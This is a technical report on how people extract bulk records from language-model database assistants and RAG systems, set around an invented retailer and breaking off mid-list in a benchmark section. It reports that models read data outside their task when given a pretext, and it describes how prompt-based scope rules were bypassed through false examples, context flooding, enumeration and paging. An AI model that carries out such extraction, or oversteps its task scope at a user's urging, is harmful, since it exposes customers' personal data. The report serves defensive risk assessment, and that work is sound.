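# Bulk Data Extraction Through Language-Model Database Assistants, and How Its Risk Is Ranked

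## How an assistant answers questions from a database

A database assistant is a deployed system in which a large language model turns a person's question into a database request and puts the result into words. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers embed such assistants in customer-support portals, web dashboards and internal analytics tools. They are useful because most business records are in relational databases, which store information in tables of rows and columns, and retrieving it normally requires SQL, a query language that few customers or support staff can write. Text-to-SQL is the translation of a question in ordinary language into SQL, and language models now do it well enough for everyday use.

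A database assistant also gives people who could not log in to the database themselves a way to get its data. Someone with access to the chat window can ask for records in any wording, and can keep asking. Bulk extraction means taking many people's records, or much of a collection, in one request or over many. How much someone can extract depends on the software that turns their questions into answers.

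This report uses an invented retailer, with made-up figures, as its running example. The retailer has 100,000 customer records and a support assistant that answers questions from them. Signed-in customers ask about their own orders, and support staff use the same assistant to look up whichever customer has contacted them. The assistant can return at most 50 records per request, a limit called the row cap, and each answer takes ten seconds.

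### One question, step by step

When a customer asks the assistant to show her orders from 2023, the application first assembles a prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, the schema (the list of tables and columns) and her question. Many systems include more. *SQL Query Engine* (Ijaz, 2026) describes an open-source pipeline that also fetches a few sample rows from every table, so real records can reach the model before it writes a query. *AGENTNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the bank JPMorganChase that adds example values and business rules.

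The model then writes the query. The survey by Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, defines the task formally as

Q̂ = arg max Pr(Q | q, S)

where q is the question, S is the schema, and Q̂ is the SQL query that the model judges most probable given both. Their worked example uses a table of orders with columns for the order number, customer number, date, year and amount. On such a table, our customer's question needs a query with two conditions: the year must be 2023 and the customer number must be hers. The first condition answers the question, while the second protects everybody else. Both come from the model, and the formula has no term for who is asking.

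Next, the application takes the SQL from the model's reply and runs it on the database. If the query fails, many systems return the error message to the model and try again. Bogdanov and colleagues allow up to four attempts, so one question may cause several queries. Ijaz's system accepts a query as soon as it runs without error and returns at least one row. That is a sensible test of whether SQL works, but it can put privacy at risk. If our customer placed no orders in 2023, the correct query returns nothing, and the system tries to repair it. The repair loop is partly meant to fix overly restrictive filters, so the model could drop the customer number. The query would then return other customers' orders, and the system would accept it.

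Finally, the application adds the returned rows to the prompt and the model writes an answer. Every returned row therefore enters the model's context, even if the answer mentions only one. With the best-scoring model in Ijaz's tests, the average query took 1.67 seconds without repairs and 4.19 seconds with them, so the retailer's assistant, at ten seconds, is rather slow by comparison.

Even strong systems get roughly one query in five wrong on BIRD, a widely used benchmark of 12,751 question-and-query pairs over 95 real-world databases. Bogdanov and colleagues report 78.1% accuracy, and the best published test result in the survey by Dave and colleagues is 81.67%. These scores count a query that picks the wrong date column the same as one that returns other people's rows, so they do not give a rate for accidental disclosure. But with errors this common, it is unwise to assume that only an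 attacker can cause a disclosure. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview*, a documentation page for its AlloyDB database, lists two separate risks of running model-written SQL: users who try to manipulate the model, and overly broad queries that the model writes in response to well-intentioned questions.

### Three designs

The example uses free text-to-SQL, in which the model may write any query that the database login permits. This makes the assistant flexible, but its limits are hard to state in advance. MCP Toolbox, a kit for connecting models to databases, includes a ready-made tool of this kind. Google warns in the kit's documentation that such tools are typically safe only with a developer in the loop, such as during prototyping or debugging.

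Fixed lookup tools limit which queries the model can run. A developer writes the queries beforehand, and the model picks one and fills in the blanks. The Toolbox documentation gives the example of a flight lookup that accepts only an airline code and a flight number. In *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, likewise recommends that developers avoid open-ended tools where possible and offer more granular ones. A lookup tool prevents unexpected queries, but the model can still pass unexpected values because it supplies the arguments. If the retailer builds a tool that takes a customer number and returns that customer's record, the tool's safety depends on which numbers the model passes and whether anything checks them.

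The third design works on text instead of tables. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches the stored passages most similar to a question and gives them to the model to answer from. *LeakSealer* (2025), which proposes a defence against leakage, used a basic version in its tests. This version ranked documents by the words they shared with the question, giving rare words more weight, and placed the top three in the prompt. Some of the test questions asked for a named person's email address, or which patient had received a certain drug. The system uses no SQL, and the number of passages it retrieves limits how much stored text one answer can reveal. Unless the developer adds a permission check, the system ranks a confidential complaint letter the same way as a public returns policy, by its similarity to the question.

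In all three designs, the model receives the personal data from outside when someone asks a question. This differs from the better-known problem of a model memorising fragments of its training data and later reproducing them. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) explicitly distinguishes data that an agent observes during a task from the extraction of training data. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) discusses both as sensitive information disclosure, and its hypothetical example of data supplied from outside is close to our retailer. An e-commerce assistant summarises orders and support tickets, but the software behind it also gives the model fields that the customer's screen never shows, such as session identifiers and internal customer numbers. Anyone who asks for the technical details of an order may receive these fields.

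A database holds complete and current records, and its owner can delete a row or withdraw permission to read it. Data that a model memorised in training is patchy, and no one can set a permission on a single person's details inside the model's weights. A retailer whose database assistant was trained on old support tickets could leak data from both sources, and fixing one leak would not fix the other.

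### One login for every user

The retailer's assistant looks up the customer's orders through a service account, a single database login under which it runs requests for all its users. The database therefore identifies the request by that account, not by the customer who asked. Without a shared account, the retailer might need a separate database user for each person, or 100,000 in all. Google Cloud presents a single shared role as a simplification.

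When the query arrives, the database can check only whether the service account may read the orders table. The account has that permission because the assistant has to serve every customer. If the model has left out the condition on the customer number, the database reports no error and returns other people's orders, up to the row cap, even though no one has broken in.

An assistant that can read more of a database than the person using it can become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with wide authority that acts on behalf of someone with less. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this as an agent carrying out a user's request to access a resource that the agent is permitted to access but the user is not. In its example, an employee asks for all salaries. She has no permission to read the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative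 tasks. Checking her password does not help, because she is who she claims to be.

A developer can add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to discuss only the signed-in customer's account, but this does not guarantee that the model will comply. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sentence sits in the same context window as any text an attacker supplies and has no priority over it. More generally, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. It therefore describes them as an "inherently confusable deputy" whose risk developers can reduce but not remove.

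Two sets of tests support this, with different weaknesses. Pedro and colleagues attacked five public applications that connect models to databases. Direct attempts to bypass restrictions on changing data succeeded in all eight pairings of application and model where the attack applied. It did not apply to at least one application, because the code blocked write queries. These tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, and this attack aimed to change data, not read it.

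Baig and colleagues tested whether eight model configurations would read data outside their task. The database was shared by several tenants, meaning client organisations such as hotels. The tool took a tenant's identifier as an argument, and the server correctly checked that the caller was entitled to access that tenant. In 41 trials, the researchers gave the model a plausible pretext for reading data outside the task. The model tried to do so in 26, and the server returned the data every time. Three of the four researchers work for the operator of the system they tested, and the sample is small, so the proportion should not be applied to other assistants. The server's behaviour is the more general finding. The server checked only what the caller was entitled to, not what the caller was working on, so a single successful manipulation could reach everything the caller was entitled to. The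 retailer's support staff may look up anyone, so their entitlement covers all 100,000 records. Each customer is entitled to one record, but a manipulation of the customers' assistant could also reach all 100,000 if the service account's permissions are the only check.

An assistant can use a shared login and still limit each customer to their own data. In Google Cloud's design, the single role can read only a restricted view of the data. The application supplies the customer's identity separately from the model's SQL, so the view returns only that customer's rows, however the question is phrased. Row-level security, a database rule that decides record by record what the current user may read, can impose similar limits. Both approaches follow OWASP's recommendation that the system holding the data, not the model, should decide what a person may see. LangChain, which makes a popular framework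 for building these assistants, tells developers to keep database permissions as narrow as possible, but says this will reduce the risks without eliminating them.

### Four terms for one incident

Bulk extraction, PII leakage, prompt injection and sensitive queries can all describe the same event, though discussions of these systems often list them as if they were separate dangers. For example, one of the retailer's customers might type text that leads the model to ignore its restriction to her own account. She could then ask for the names and addresses of people who bought blood-glucose meters, and continue until she had several thousand records.

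The text she typed is a prompt injection, text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not authorise. This one is direct because the user typed it. An indirect injection is placed in data that the model reads, such as a product review or a support ticket. The term refers to the technique, whatever damage it does. Pedro and colleagues describe a job board on which a planted instruction makes the assistant tell applicants that there are no vacancies, without exposing any personal data. Definitions differ on whether intent matters. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* also counts input that alters the model's behaviour by accident.

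Her question about glucose meters is a sensitive query, a request whose answer, alone or combined with other answers, reveals protected information. Names and sales figures for meters are each harmless in most settings, but together they suggest who has diabetes. *SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of rule that such queries can break. The first protects a column, such as pupils' learning disabilities, the second protects every row about a certain person, and the third forbids only a combination, such as names together with disability status. A query is sensitive whatever the asker's motives, and a pharmacist with proper authority could ask the same question without doing anything wrong.

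PII leakage is the disclosure of personally identifiable information to someone not entitled to it, whether or not there was an attack. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a case with no attacker. An employee asks a personnel assistant about company benefits, and the assistant, which has unrestricted access to the employee database, includes the chief executive's home address in its reply. The LeakSealer researchers labelled 1,048 interactions with their test system and counted an answer as a leak only if it added to what the question already contained about a person, so repeating an address the user had just typed did not count.

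Finally, bulk extraction refers to how much data is taken. It can happen without injection, since an assistant without proper checks may return record after record in response to ordinary questions. The data also need not be personal. For example, someone might copy a company's whole collection of internal manuals. In the glucose-meter case, the term distinguishes the loss of several thousand records from the loss of one. A risk register that scores the four terms as separate threats would count that incident four times.

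## Taking many records through generated SQL and lookup tools

Someone can try to extract other people's records from the retailer's assistant in three ways. She can send one over-broad request that matches far more people than she is allowed to see. She can enumerate identifiers, asking for one customer number after another. Or she can page through the table in slices small enough to pass as ordinary work. If the assistant omits the relevant check, none of these requires much technical skill, and an honest user might send many of the same requests.

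### One over-broad request

An over-broad request asks about a group, such as everyone who ordered in 2023 or every customer in a certain town. It works if nothing outside the model checks that the user may read every row the query matches. The request need not look suspicious, so a filter that looks for hostile wording may miss it. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant for a data dictionary, a guide to what each table contains, with sample rows from every tax table. The assistant uses its shared service account to open a restricted table of taxpayers and puts real people's records in the guide.

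A row cap only partly limits the damage from one such request, because it usually counts rows in a query's result, and SQL can put many people's data into one row. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has a function that joins values from many rows into a single piece of text. Analysts routinely use functions like this, and Ijaz needed a conversion rule for one when moving the BIRD benchmark to PostgreSQL. Such a query could return a thousand email addresses as one row, well within a cap of 50. The application therefore needs to limit the size of the answer as well as the number of rows.

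A cap may also apply to each query instead of each question. *RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from JPMorganChase whose query tool returns up to 100 rows by default. The model can take up to eight turns on one question and run a query on most of them, so it may receive several hundred rows before it finishes. It also has a tool that searches stored values and another that profiles columns and returns samples from them, each with its own separate limits. Someone assessing a similar assistant would have to add up what every tool can return for one question.

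Some developers try to prevent overly broad requests with scope rules in the prompt, which tell the model which tables or people a user may ask about. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Park tested such rules for the security company Trend Micro. Park built an agent, Pandora, and connected it to Chinook, a sample database representing an application with both per-user and restricted data. Pandora classified each question before a model wrote the SQL, and the prompts for both steps prohibited access to the restricted tables.

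A direct request for employee records produced an error. Park then gave the model invented examples of questions and answers that linked the signed-in user's name with the restricted tables, and repeated a false claim about whose data the tables held. This got past both prompts. The step that runs the SQL involves no model and applied no scope rule, so nothing at that step blocked the query. Park tested one purpose-built agent, so the demonstration does not show how often the technique would work elsewhere. It does suggest that a second prompt with the same rule adds less protection than an independent safeguard would, because the same false story can defeat both prompts.

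Wang and colleagues tested prompt-based rules more recently on four open-source data agents (assistants that plan and run several steps of analysis) and two commercial services, Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery agent. One of their techniques starts with a long series of harmless requests, which fill the model's context until the rules have less influence, and then asks for something the rules forbid. It never succeeded on Databricks, where the agent often cited its policy when it declined. It succeeded in 24% of tests on BigQuery and in between 0% and 64% on the open-source agents. When the researchers changed only the model in one open-source agent, the success rate was 12% with both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, 28% with Gemini 3 Flash and 44% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

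Each of these percentages comes from only 25 tests. Wang and colleagues also counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even one confined to a single reply, so the percentages do not measure bulk extraction. But bulk extraction usually takes many requests and therefore a long session, and in long sessions the models were more likely to break a rule they had followed earlier.

### Finding out what the database holds

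Before requesting the employee records, Park's attacker had to learn what the employee table was called. Park wanted to learn how the service worked and which tables it used, and did not try to recover the exact wording of Pandora's prompts, which users could not see. Such reconnaissance makes later requests more precise, so they are less likely to fail or return useless rows.

Klisura and Rios (2025), in *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities*, automated this reconnaissance. They began with 50 inputs, a mix of random characters and questions about the database's structure, and collected the SQL that the target model wrote in reply. GPT-4 then estimated the schema from this SQL, including likely tables that had not yet appeared. It used that estimate to write 30 more questions in ordinary language. For a university database, it might ask which courses students were taking, because the resulting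 SQL would have to name the tables for courses and enrolments. Finally, GPT-4 assembled a full schema from all the replies.

The researchers scored the result with F1, a measure that combines the share of guessed names that are correct with the share of real names found. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The highest score for table names was 0.994, against a version of Code Llama on Spider, a benchmark of 200 databases. Column names were harder to reconstruct. On BIRD, whose databases are larger and messier, the score against the same model was 0.983 for tables but 0.497 for columns. With GPT-4 as the target, increasing the number of opening inputs from 50 to 300 raised the column score on BIRD from 0.352 to 0.601.

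Klisura and Rios also tried a protective prompt that told the model not to answer nonsense or questions about the schema. With GPT-4 on BIRD, it cut the score for a single direct request from 0.390 to 0.010, so a developer who tested only that request would have thought the problem solved. For the full series of questions, it cut the score only from 0.942 to 0.680. The opening inputs alone scored 0.634, even though they were the nonsense and schema questions that the prompt told the model to refuse.

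These measurements are now mainly of historical interest, since the targets were models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 and the databases averaged only five to seven tables. The attack also requires the user to see the generated SQL. Tools for analysts often show it so that they can check the query, but a shop has no reason to show it to customers. Hiding the SQL would remove the most direct source of table names, though error messages and answers can still reveal some.

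Developers cannot simply withhold the schema, because the model needs it to write usable queries. In tests on an Oracle database, *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) reports a grounding score of 2.2% without schema information and 62.6% when the system supplied the current schema. The paper lists dataset leakage and doubtful generalisation to other schemas as serious threats to its results, so the size of the gain may differ on other databases. As a compromise, Klisura and Rios recommend including in the prompt only the parts of the schema that the current user may access. The prompt for the retailer's customer assistant would then leave out the payroll table.

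Kakkar and colleagues put each column's lowest and highest values in the prompt, along with the schema and sample data. If the retailer did the same, anyone who got the model to reveal its prompt would learn the lowest and highest customer numbers, which an attacker needs to enumerate the records. Wang and colleagues built their test attacks from the target databases' real table and column names. Their success rates therefore apply to attackers who already know those names, and an attacker who doesn't would probably do worse at first.

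### One identifier after another

Enumeration works when an assistant returns a record to anyone who supplies its identifier, without checking whether the record belongs to them. Web developers have long known the same flaw in ordinary sites, where changing a number in a web address could open someone else's invoice. A fixed lookup tool can also have this flaw, because the model still supplies the number.

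Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) shows how this happens. Researchers at the security company used Microsoft Copilot Studio, a product for building assistants without programming, to build a travel-booking assistant and connect it to a file of invented customers and card details. The assistant could create, retrieve and change bookings, and the researchers gave it "restrictive instructions". They chose an action that retrieves one item over a similar one that retrieves several, so that a user would see only one reservation at a time.

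The restriction applied to each run of the action, but the model could run the action any number of times. When the researchers asked for reservations 23 to 25, the assistant retrieved each one in turn and returned the card details for all three in one message. The researchers had needed a known prompt-injection technique to make the assistant list its tools, but they got the card details with an ordinary question.

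Three dummy records are a small sample, and Tenable sells a product for securing AI systems. The company also designed the assistant, so the test cannot show how many real deployments have the same fault. The test does show that a tool that returns one record at a time still permits bulk extraction if the model can call it repeatedly and nothing checks that each record belongs to the signed-in user. Limiting calls per message would have slowed the loss, while an ownership check would have stopped it at the first reservation that belonged to someone else.

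The numbers 23, 24 and 25 were also easy to guess. If our retailer numbers its customers from 1 to 100,000, every guess in that range finds a real person. If it scattered the same customers at random over ten million possible numbers, only one guess in 100 would succeed. With random 16-digit numbers, the proportion would be about one in 100 billion. Long random identifiers are worth having, but they are a poor substitute for a check on ownership, because customer numbers appear on receipts and in emails, and an attacker doesn't need them if the assistant also searches by surname or postcode.

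An ownership check suits customers, who should each see only their own record. It does much less against a stolen or misused staff account, because support staff are allowed to look up any customer.

### Paging through permitted slices

Paging works because a limit on each answer does not limit the total. It succeeds only if the assistant keeps no running count of how many people's records one user has already received. Wang and colleagues found that the systems they studied generally lacked this check. Policies governed one tool call at a time, and nothing tracked what a whole session had disclosed.

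The mathematics of paging predates language models. In *Optimal Algorithms for Crawling a Hidden Database in the Web*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2012) studied sites whose search forms return at most k records per query, such as the car-trading site Yahoo! Autos, where k was 1,000. If more than k records match, the site returns k of them and signals that there are others. Repeating the query may bring back the same k records, so the collector has to change it. The simplest method in the paper splits a field's range in half, for instance into cheaper and more expensive cars, and keeps halving until each slice contains at most k records.

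For a table of n records, collecting everything takes at least n/k queries. When all the searchable fields are numeric, the best algorithm that Sheng and colleagues found needs at most a constant multiple of

d × n/k

queries, where d is the number of fields. Fields made up of categories, such as a car's make or body style, can be much harder. With two or more such fields, at least one of them having many possible values, collecting a large table may be infeasible in the worst case. Real data proved easier. About 200 queries were enough to collect 69,768 records from Yahoo! Autos, where the theoretical minimum was 70.

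An attacker may want only part of a table, as the customer in our earlier example wanted only the buyers of blood-glucose meters. *Digging Deeper into Deep Web Databases by Breaking Through the Top-k Barrier* (2012) addresses this narrower task of getting more than the first k matches for one chosen query, again by reformulating it. The number of queries needed then depends on the number of matches, which may be a few thousand instead of 100,000.

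A database assistant with free text-to-SQL is usually easier to page through than a web form. In the Yahoo! Autos example, the collector could search only by the form's fields, which were make, body style, price and mileage. SQL can sort a table by customer number and skip the rows already returned, so each query can return exactly as many rows as the cap allows, with no overlap. The query tool in Kakkar and colleagues' system also reports whether it cut off the result. If the assistant passes this on to the user, as a helpful one would, an attacker also learns that there is more to collect.

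Wang and colleagues ran the closest published tests of this weakness, combining permitted queries to reconstruct protected records. When the attacker issued the queries step by step, the technique never worked on Databricks, but it worked in 12% of tests on BigQuery and in between 8% and 44% on the open-source agents. Reconstructing a protected value takes more care than copying a table in slices, because the attacker has to choose queries whose combined answers reveal something that no single answer contains. An attacker would not need to reconstruct anything if a support assistant returned full customer records.

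### How many records, and how fast

A simple formula gives the yield of all three routes:

records taken = requests × rows per answer × success rate

Rows per answer should count the people whose records one reply can contain, allowing for repeated tool calls and rows that hold more than one person. The success rate is the number of new records obtained divided by the number the attacker would have obtained if every answer had been successful and full. Refusals and answers that repeat records the attacker already has both lower the rate.

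If every request to our retailer's assistant succeeds and returns 50 new customers, taking all 100,000 requires 2,000 requests. At ten seconds each, this takes about 5.6 hours. Ten seconds is realistic for databases larger than the small test ones mentioned earlier. On BIRD, Ijaz's system averaged between 8.7 and 36 seconds per question, depending on the model, with up to five repair attempts.

The Yahoo! Autos result gives an idea of how much overlapping slices reduce the number of records extracted. Its 200 queries could have returned 200,000 records but produced 69,768, a success rate of about 0.35. The table applies this rate and some other assumptions to the invented retailer.

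| Records per answer | Success rate | Requests needed | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 50 | 1 | 2,000 | 5.6 hours |
| 50 | 0.35 | about 5,700 | about 16 hours |
| 5 | 1 | 20,000 | 2.3 days |
| 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 11.6 days |

Even a cap of one record delays the loss of the whole table by less than two weeks. These times also assume that the attacker waits for each answer before sending the next request. With ten simultaneous sessions, the 5.6 hours become 33 minutes, unless the application limits each person's sessions or requests. A row cap therefore slows extraction, which helps only if someone notices it or another rule stops it in time.

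Putting a published attack success rate into the formula would usually be a mistake, because that rate is the share of prepared attacks that worked, not the share of requests that would work in a long extraction. The 12% that Wang and colleagues report, for example, is three of 25 attacks. An attacker can try different approaches until one succeeds, then use it 2,000 times. If each attempt independently had a 12% chance, ten attempts would give about a 72% chance of at least one success. After that, the success rate for the remaining requests could be close to 1, or could fall to zero if the operator noticed and fixed the fault. Attempts are not really independent, but the calculation shows why a low success rate in a test is weak reassurance about bulk extraction.

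The formula also shows when extraction is not worth the effort. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports manipulating two commercial text-to-SQL services into producing harmful SQL. It also describes a method for systems that never display the value an attacker wants. The attacker asks questions whose answers show only whether a guess about the value is true, and recovers the value one character at a time. If there are 128 possible characters, repeatedly halving the possibilities identifies each character in seven questions. A ten-letter surname would take 70 requests, or about 12 minutes on our retailer's assistant. All 100,000 surnames, averaging ten letters, would take seven million requests and more than two years. The method suits a single valuable secret, such as a password, much better than a customer table.

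### Why developers set caps and read-only rules

Many text-to-SQL systems have a row cap, but the developer may have added it only to protect the server, without considering extraction. Ijaz's default of 50 rows is meant to prevent "memory exhaustion from runaway queries". Kakkar and colleagues list their default of 100 among their sandbox's resource limits, with a five-second timeout and a limit on computing steps. These are good reasons for a cap, but an engineer may then raise it when the server gets more memory, without asking anyone responsible for privacy. If the retailer relies on the 50-row cap to protect privacy, it should record that purpose next to the setting.

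Read-only access is similarly misunderstood. It does not prevent bulk extraction, because over-broad requests, enumeration and paging only read data. A read-only rule protects the data's integrity (nobody improperly changes it) but not its confidentiality (only the right people see it). Ijaz applies the rule at the database driver, so the database rejects a command to delete or alter records even if the model writes one. Ijaz rightly considers this more reliable than an instruction in the prompt. Kakkar and colleagues also allow only queries that read, and describe the benefit as preventing writes and schema changes.

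The researchers attacked Tenable's travel agent in both ways. They retrieved other customers' card details, and they changed the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0 using the assistant's permission to edit bookings. Read-only access would have prevented the price change but would not have protected the card details. An assessor who finds "read-only" in a list of safeguards can lower the score for tampering, but should leave the score for bulk extraction unchanged.

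### Limiting the total

A cumulative quota is a limit on the number of distinct records one user may see over a period, across all requests. Suppose the retailer lets each user see 20 distinct customers a day. The row cap no longer determines how long extraction takes. The total is now

100,000 ÷ 20 = 5,000 account-days

where one account-day is one account used up to its quota for one day. A single account would need 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, for a task that previously took an afternoon.

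A limit on requests is much weaker than the quota because it doesn't count what leaves the database. Sheng and colleagues observe that most sites restrict how many queries one internet address can send in a day. If the retailer allowed 100 requests a day, each with up to 50 records, a user could take 5,000 records daily and finish in 20 days. The quota also does not penalise an employee who asks ten questions about the same customer.

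Extraction time falls in proportion to the number of accounts an attacker controls. The 5,000 account-days take 500 days with ten accounts, 50 days with 100, and five days with 1,000. The quota's protection depends on how hard accounts are to get. If anyone with an email address can register as a customer, 1,000 accounts may be easy to get, and a quota of 20 would be far too generous anyway for customers, who should see only their own records. Staff accounts are harder to get because an attacker would have to steal them or recruit their owners, and each additional one increases the chance of discovery. The quota is therefore most useful for the retailer's support staff, for whom an ownership check does little.

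The quota must be high enough for legitimate work. If a support agent normally helps 40 customers a day, a limit of 20 would stop her halfway through, and a manager would soon ask for an exemption. A limit of 60 would let her work normally, but it would reduce the effort needed to copy the whole table from 5,000 account-days to about 1,667. Even at 60, the quota would greatly reduce a realistic loss. Someone who controlled one staff account for 30 days could take at most 1,800 records, or 1.8% of the table. Without a quota, they could take the whole table on the first day. Neither limit would protect a person whose address a stalker wants, because finding it takes only one request.

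The retailer also has to decide whose use to count and what to count. All queries reach the database through one service account, so a quota on that login would add up everyone's use and soon block all the staff. A counter attached to a chat would restart whenever the user opened a new one. The application therefore has to keep a total for each signed-in person across sessions. It also has to identify each customer in every result, which is straightforward with a fixed lookup tool that always returns a customer number. With free text-to-SQL, the model may write a query that returns names or email addresses without customer numbers, or joins hundreds of them into one field. The application cannot count the people in such a result, so the retailer would have to restrict the form of the queries before it could enforce the quota.

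## Taking a document collection through repeated retrieval

Some of the retailer's information is in documents instead of tables. Suppose it has 10,000 passages from complaint letters, chat transcripts and staff notes, and the assistant uses RAG to fetch 20 of them for each question. A user cannot page through the collection as she could through a table, because she cannot name a passage or ask for the next one. To copy the collection, she has to ask questions that keep bringing up new passages, and the model has to repeat those passages in its answers, because she sees nothing else.

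### Reaching a passage and copying it

In most published attacks, each message has two parts. One mentions a subject, such as diabetes, to steer the search towards passages about it. The other asks the model to reproduce those passages. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), which extends such attacks to the memories that AI agents store, notes that earlier methods differ mainly in how they choose the subject.

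Even a model that repeats everything reveals only 20 letters if the search returns the same 20 every time. A user may also reach the whole collection but obtain little of its text, because the model summarises everything. In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) measured both how many documents an attacker reached and how many the attacker recovered. They attacked five assistants, each with 1,000 public documents, using up to 1,000 requests per attack. They counted a document as reached if the system retrieved it for a question that got a useful answer. They counted it as recovered only if the attacker's copy scored above 0.5 on ROUGE-L, a scale from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

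On a collection of scientific papers, a method that asks only ordinary questions reached 84.1% of the documents but recovered 0.5%. The researchers' own method, which asks the model to copy, reached 97.3% and recovered 96.9%. The 0.5% should not reassure the retailer much, because an answer can paraphrase a complaint letter and still give the customer's name and illness. But the 84.1% may overstate the loss, because a document counts as reached even if the answer used only one fact from it.

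*Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the ordinary-question method and also tested whether the answers were good enough to build a rival service. Substitute assistants built from them answered between 38% and 53% of the test questions. An older method had reached 51% of the scientific papers, but a substitute built from its output answered fewer than 2% of the questions. An attacker can therefore reach half of a collection without getting much of commercial value. The privacy risk is different, because a few facts about one patient can do harm even if they are no use to a competitor.

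### How coverage grows with each request

A simple formula estimates how quickly repeated questions cover a collection. Assume that each request retrieves k different passages out of N, that every passage is equally likely to be among them, and that the requests are independent. One request then has a k/N chance of retrieving a given passage and a 1 − k/N chance of missing it. The chance that T requests all miss it is (1 − k/N)^T, so the expected share of the collection that the system retrieves at least once is

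coverage = 1 − (1 − k/N)^T

For the retailer, N is 10,000 and k is 20.

| Requests | Expected coverage | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.5% | 8 minutes |
| 500 | 63% | 1.4 hours |
| 1,500 | 95% | 4.2 hours |
| 2,300 | 99% | 6.4 hours |

If no passage came up twice, 500 requests would retrieve the whole collection. Because of repeats, the number of new passages per request falls from 20 at the start to about seven once the attacker has 63% of the collection, and to one at 95%. Money is unlikely to be an obstacle. Yao and colleagues cite a price of $20 per 1,000 requests for one commercial search service, so 1,500 requests would cost $30.

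Fetching fewer passages per question slows extraction, as a lower row cap does. If the retailer's assistant fetched three passages instead of 20, reaching 95% would take about 10,000 requests, or a little over a day. Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *ALDEN* that leakage grew as they raised the number of passages fetched per question (k) from one to nine.

The formula describes only retrieval. If the model repeats each retrieved passage with probability r, the attacker receives an average of r × k passages per request, so r × k replaces k in the formula. Suppose a defence makes the retailer's model withhold half of the retrieved passages. After 1,500 requests, the attacker would have 78% of the collection instead of 95%, and would need 3,000 requests to reach 95%. Because this defence only doubles the number of requests needed, its value depends on whether something else, such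 as a quota, limits how many the attacker can send.

### Uneven retrieval and better questions

Retrieval is not really random, because some passages resemble many questions and others resemble very few. Suppose half of the retailer's passages concern common subjects, such as late deliveries, and fill 18 of the 20 places in a typical result. After 1,500 requests, the attacker would have over 99% of that half but only 45% of the other, which is 72% of the whole collection. The passages she missed would mostly concern unusual subjects, and may well include the most sensitive letters.

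Published attacks retrieve much less than the formula predicts. Yao and colleagues used collections of 1,000 documents and retrieved ten per question. After 1,000 requests, their average coverage was 66.8%, while the formula gives more than 99.9%. Reaching 70% took 568 requests on a set of medical conversations and 4,040 on a set of COVID-19 research, compared with the 120 predicted by the formula. Some of the gap comes from refusals, which the researchers counted as retrieving nothing. But when Coşğun and colleagues simulated an attacker who received a perfect copy of every retrieved passage, taking half of one collection still required 412 requests, compared with about 138 under the formula.

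The earliest attacks, from 2024, took their questions from fixed sources such as web pages, so they could not adapt to what they had already found. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, 250 requests using one of these methods extracted 650 passages, but only 103 different ones. Several other totals in the paper exceed 750, the most that 250 requests could return at three passages each, so its comparisons need some caution. Later methods use the answers to choose the next question. Some generate text unlike the passages already extracted, some continue those passages, and some pick out keywords to ask about. Yao and colleagues' program maps the people, things and relationships found so far and generates questions about the gaps. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) applies a similar approach to collections of images.

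Yao and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee for an attacker who always asks the question expected to retrieve the most new passages. On average, she gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best possible adaptive strategy would get with the same number of requests. She cannot follow this rule exactly because the service does not tell her which passages it retrieved, so practical methods have to use the answers to estimate how many new passages each question would retrieve. The 63% is a share of the best possible result, not of the collection.

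An attacker could therefore take more or less than the formula's estimate. For the methods published so far, the formula would probably overstate the retailer's loss, but a better method could outperform random retrieval. The only firm limit is the minimum of 500 requests, and even that assumes the assistant runs only one search, for 20 passages, per request.

### The 2026 benchmark

Results from different papers are hard to compare. Coşğun and colleagues matched two of their assistants to those of Yao and colleagues, using the same language model, 1,000 documents from the same sources and ten passages per question. Both teams tested RAGThief, a method that continues passages it has already stolen. With 1,000 requests, it reached 13% of the COVID-19 collection in Yao and colleagues' tests and 86% in Coşğun and colleagues' tests. Differences in the prompts, code or document samples could have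 contributed to this gap. Both teams were also comparing RAGThief with a method of their own.

In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks and four defences under the same conditions. Their main collections were medical conversations, emails from the failed energy company Enron, Harry Potter text and encyclopaedia entries about Pokémon. They used three retrieval models of different sizes and four language models that are now well behind the strongest ones: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

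The benchmark has separate measures for each stage and for the two together:

- The retrieval score is the number of distinct target passages retrieved, divided by the number of all passages retrieved, including repeats.
- The generation score is the average similarity between the answers and the retrieved passages, in wording or in meaning.
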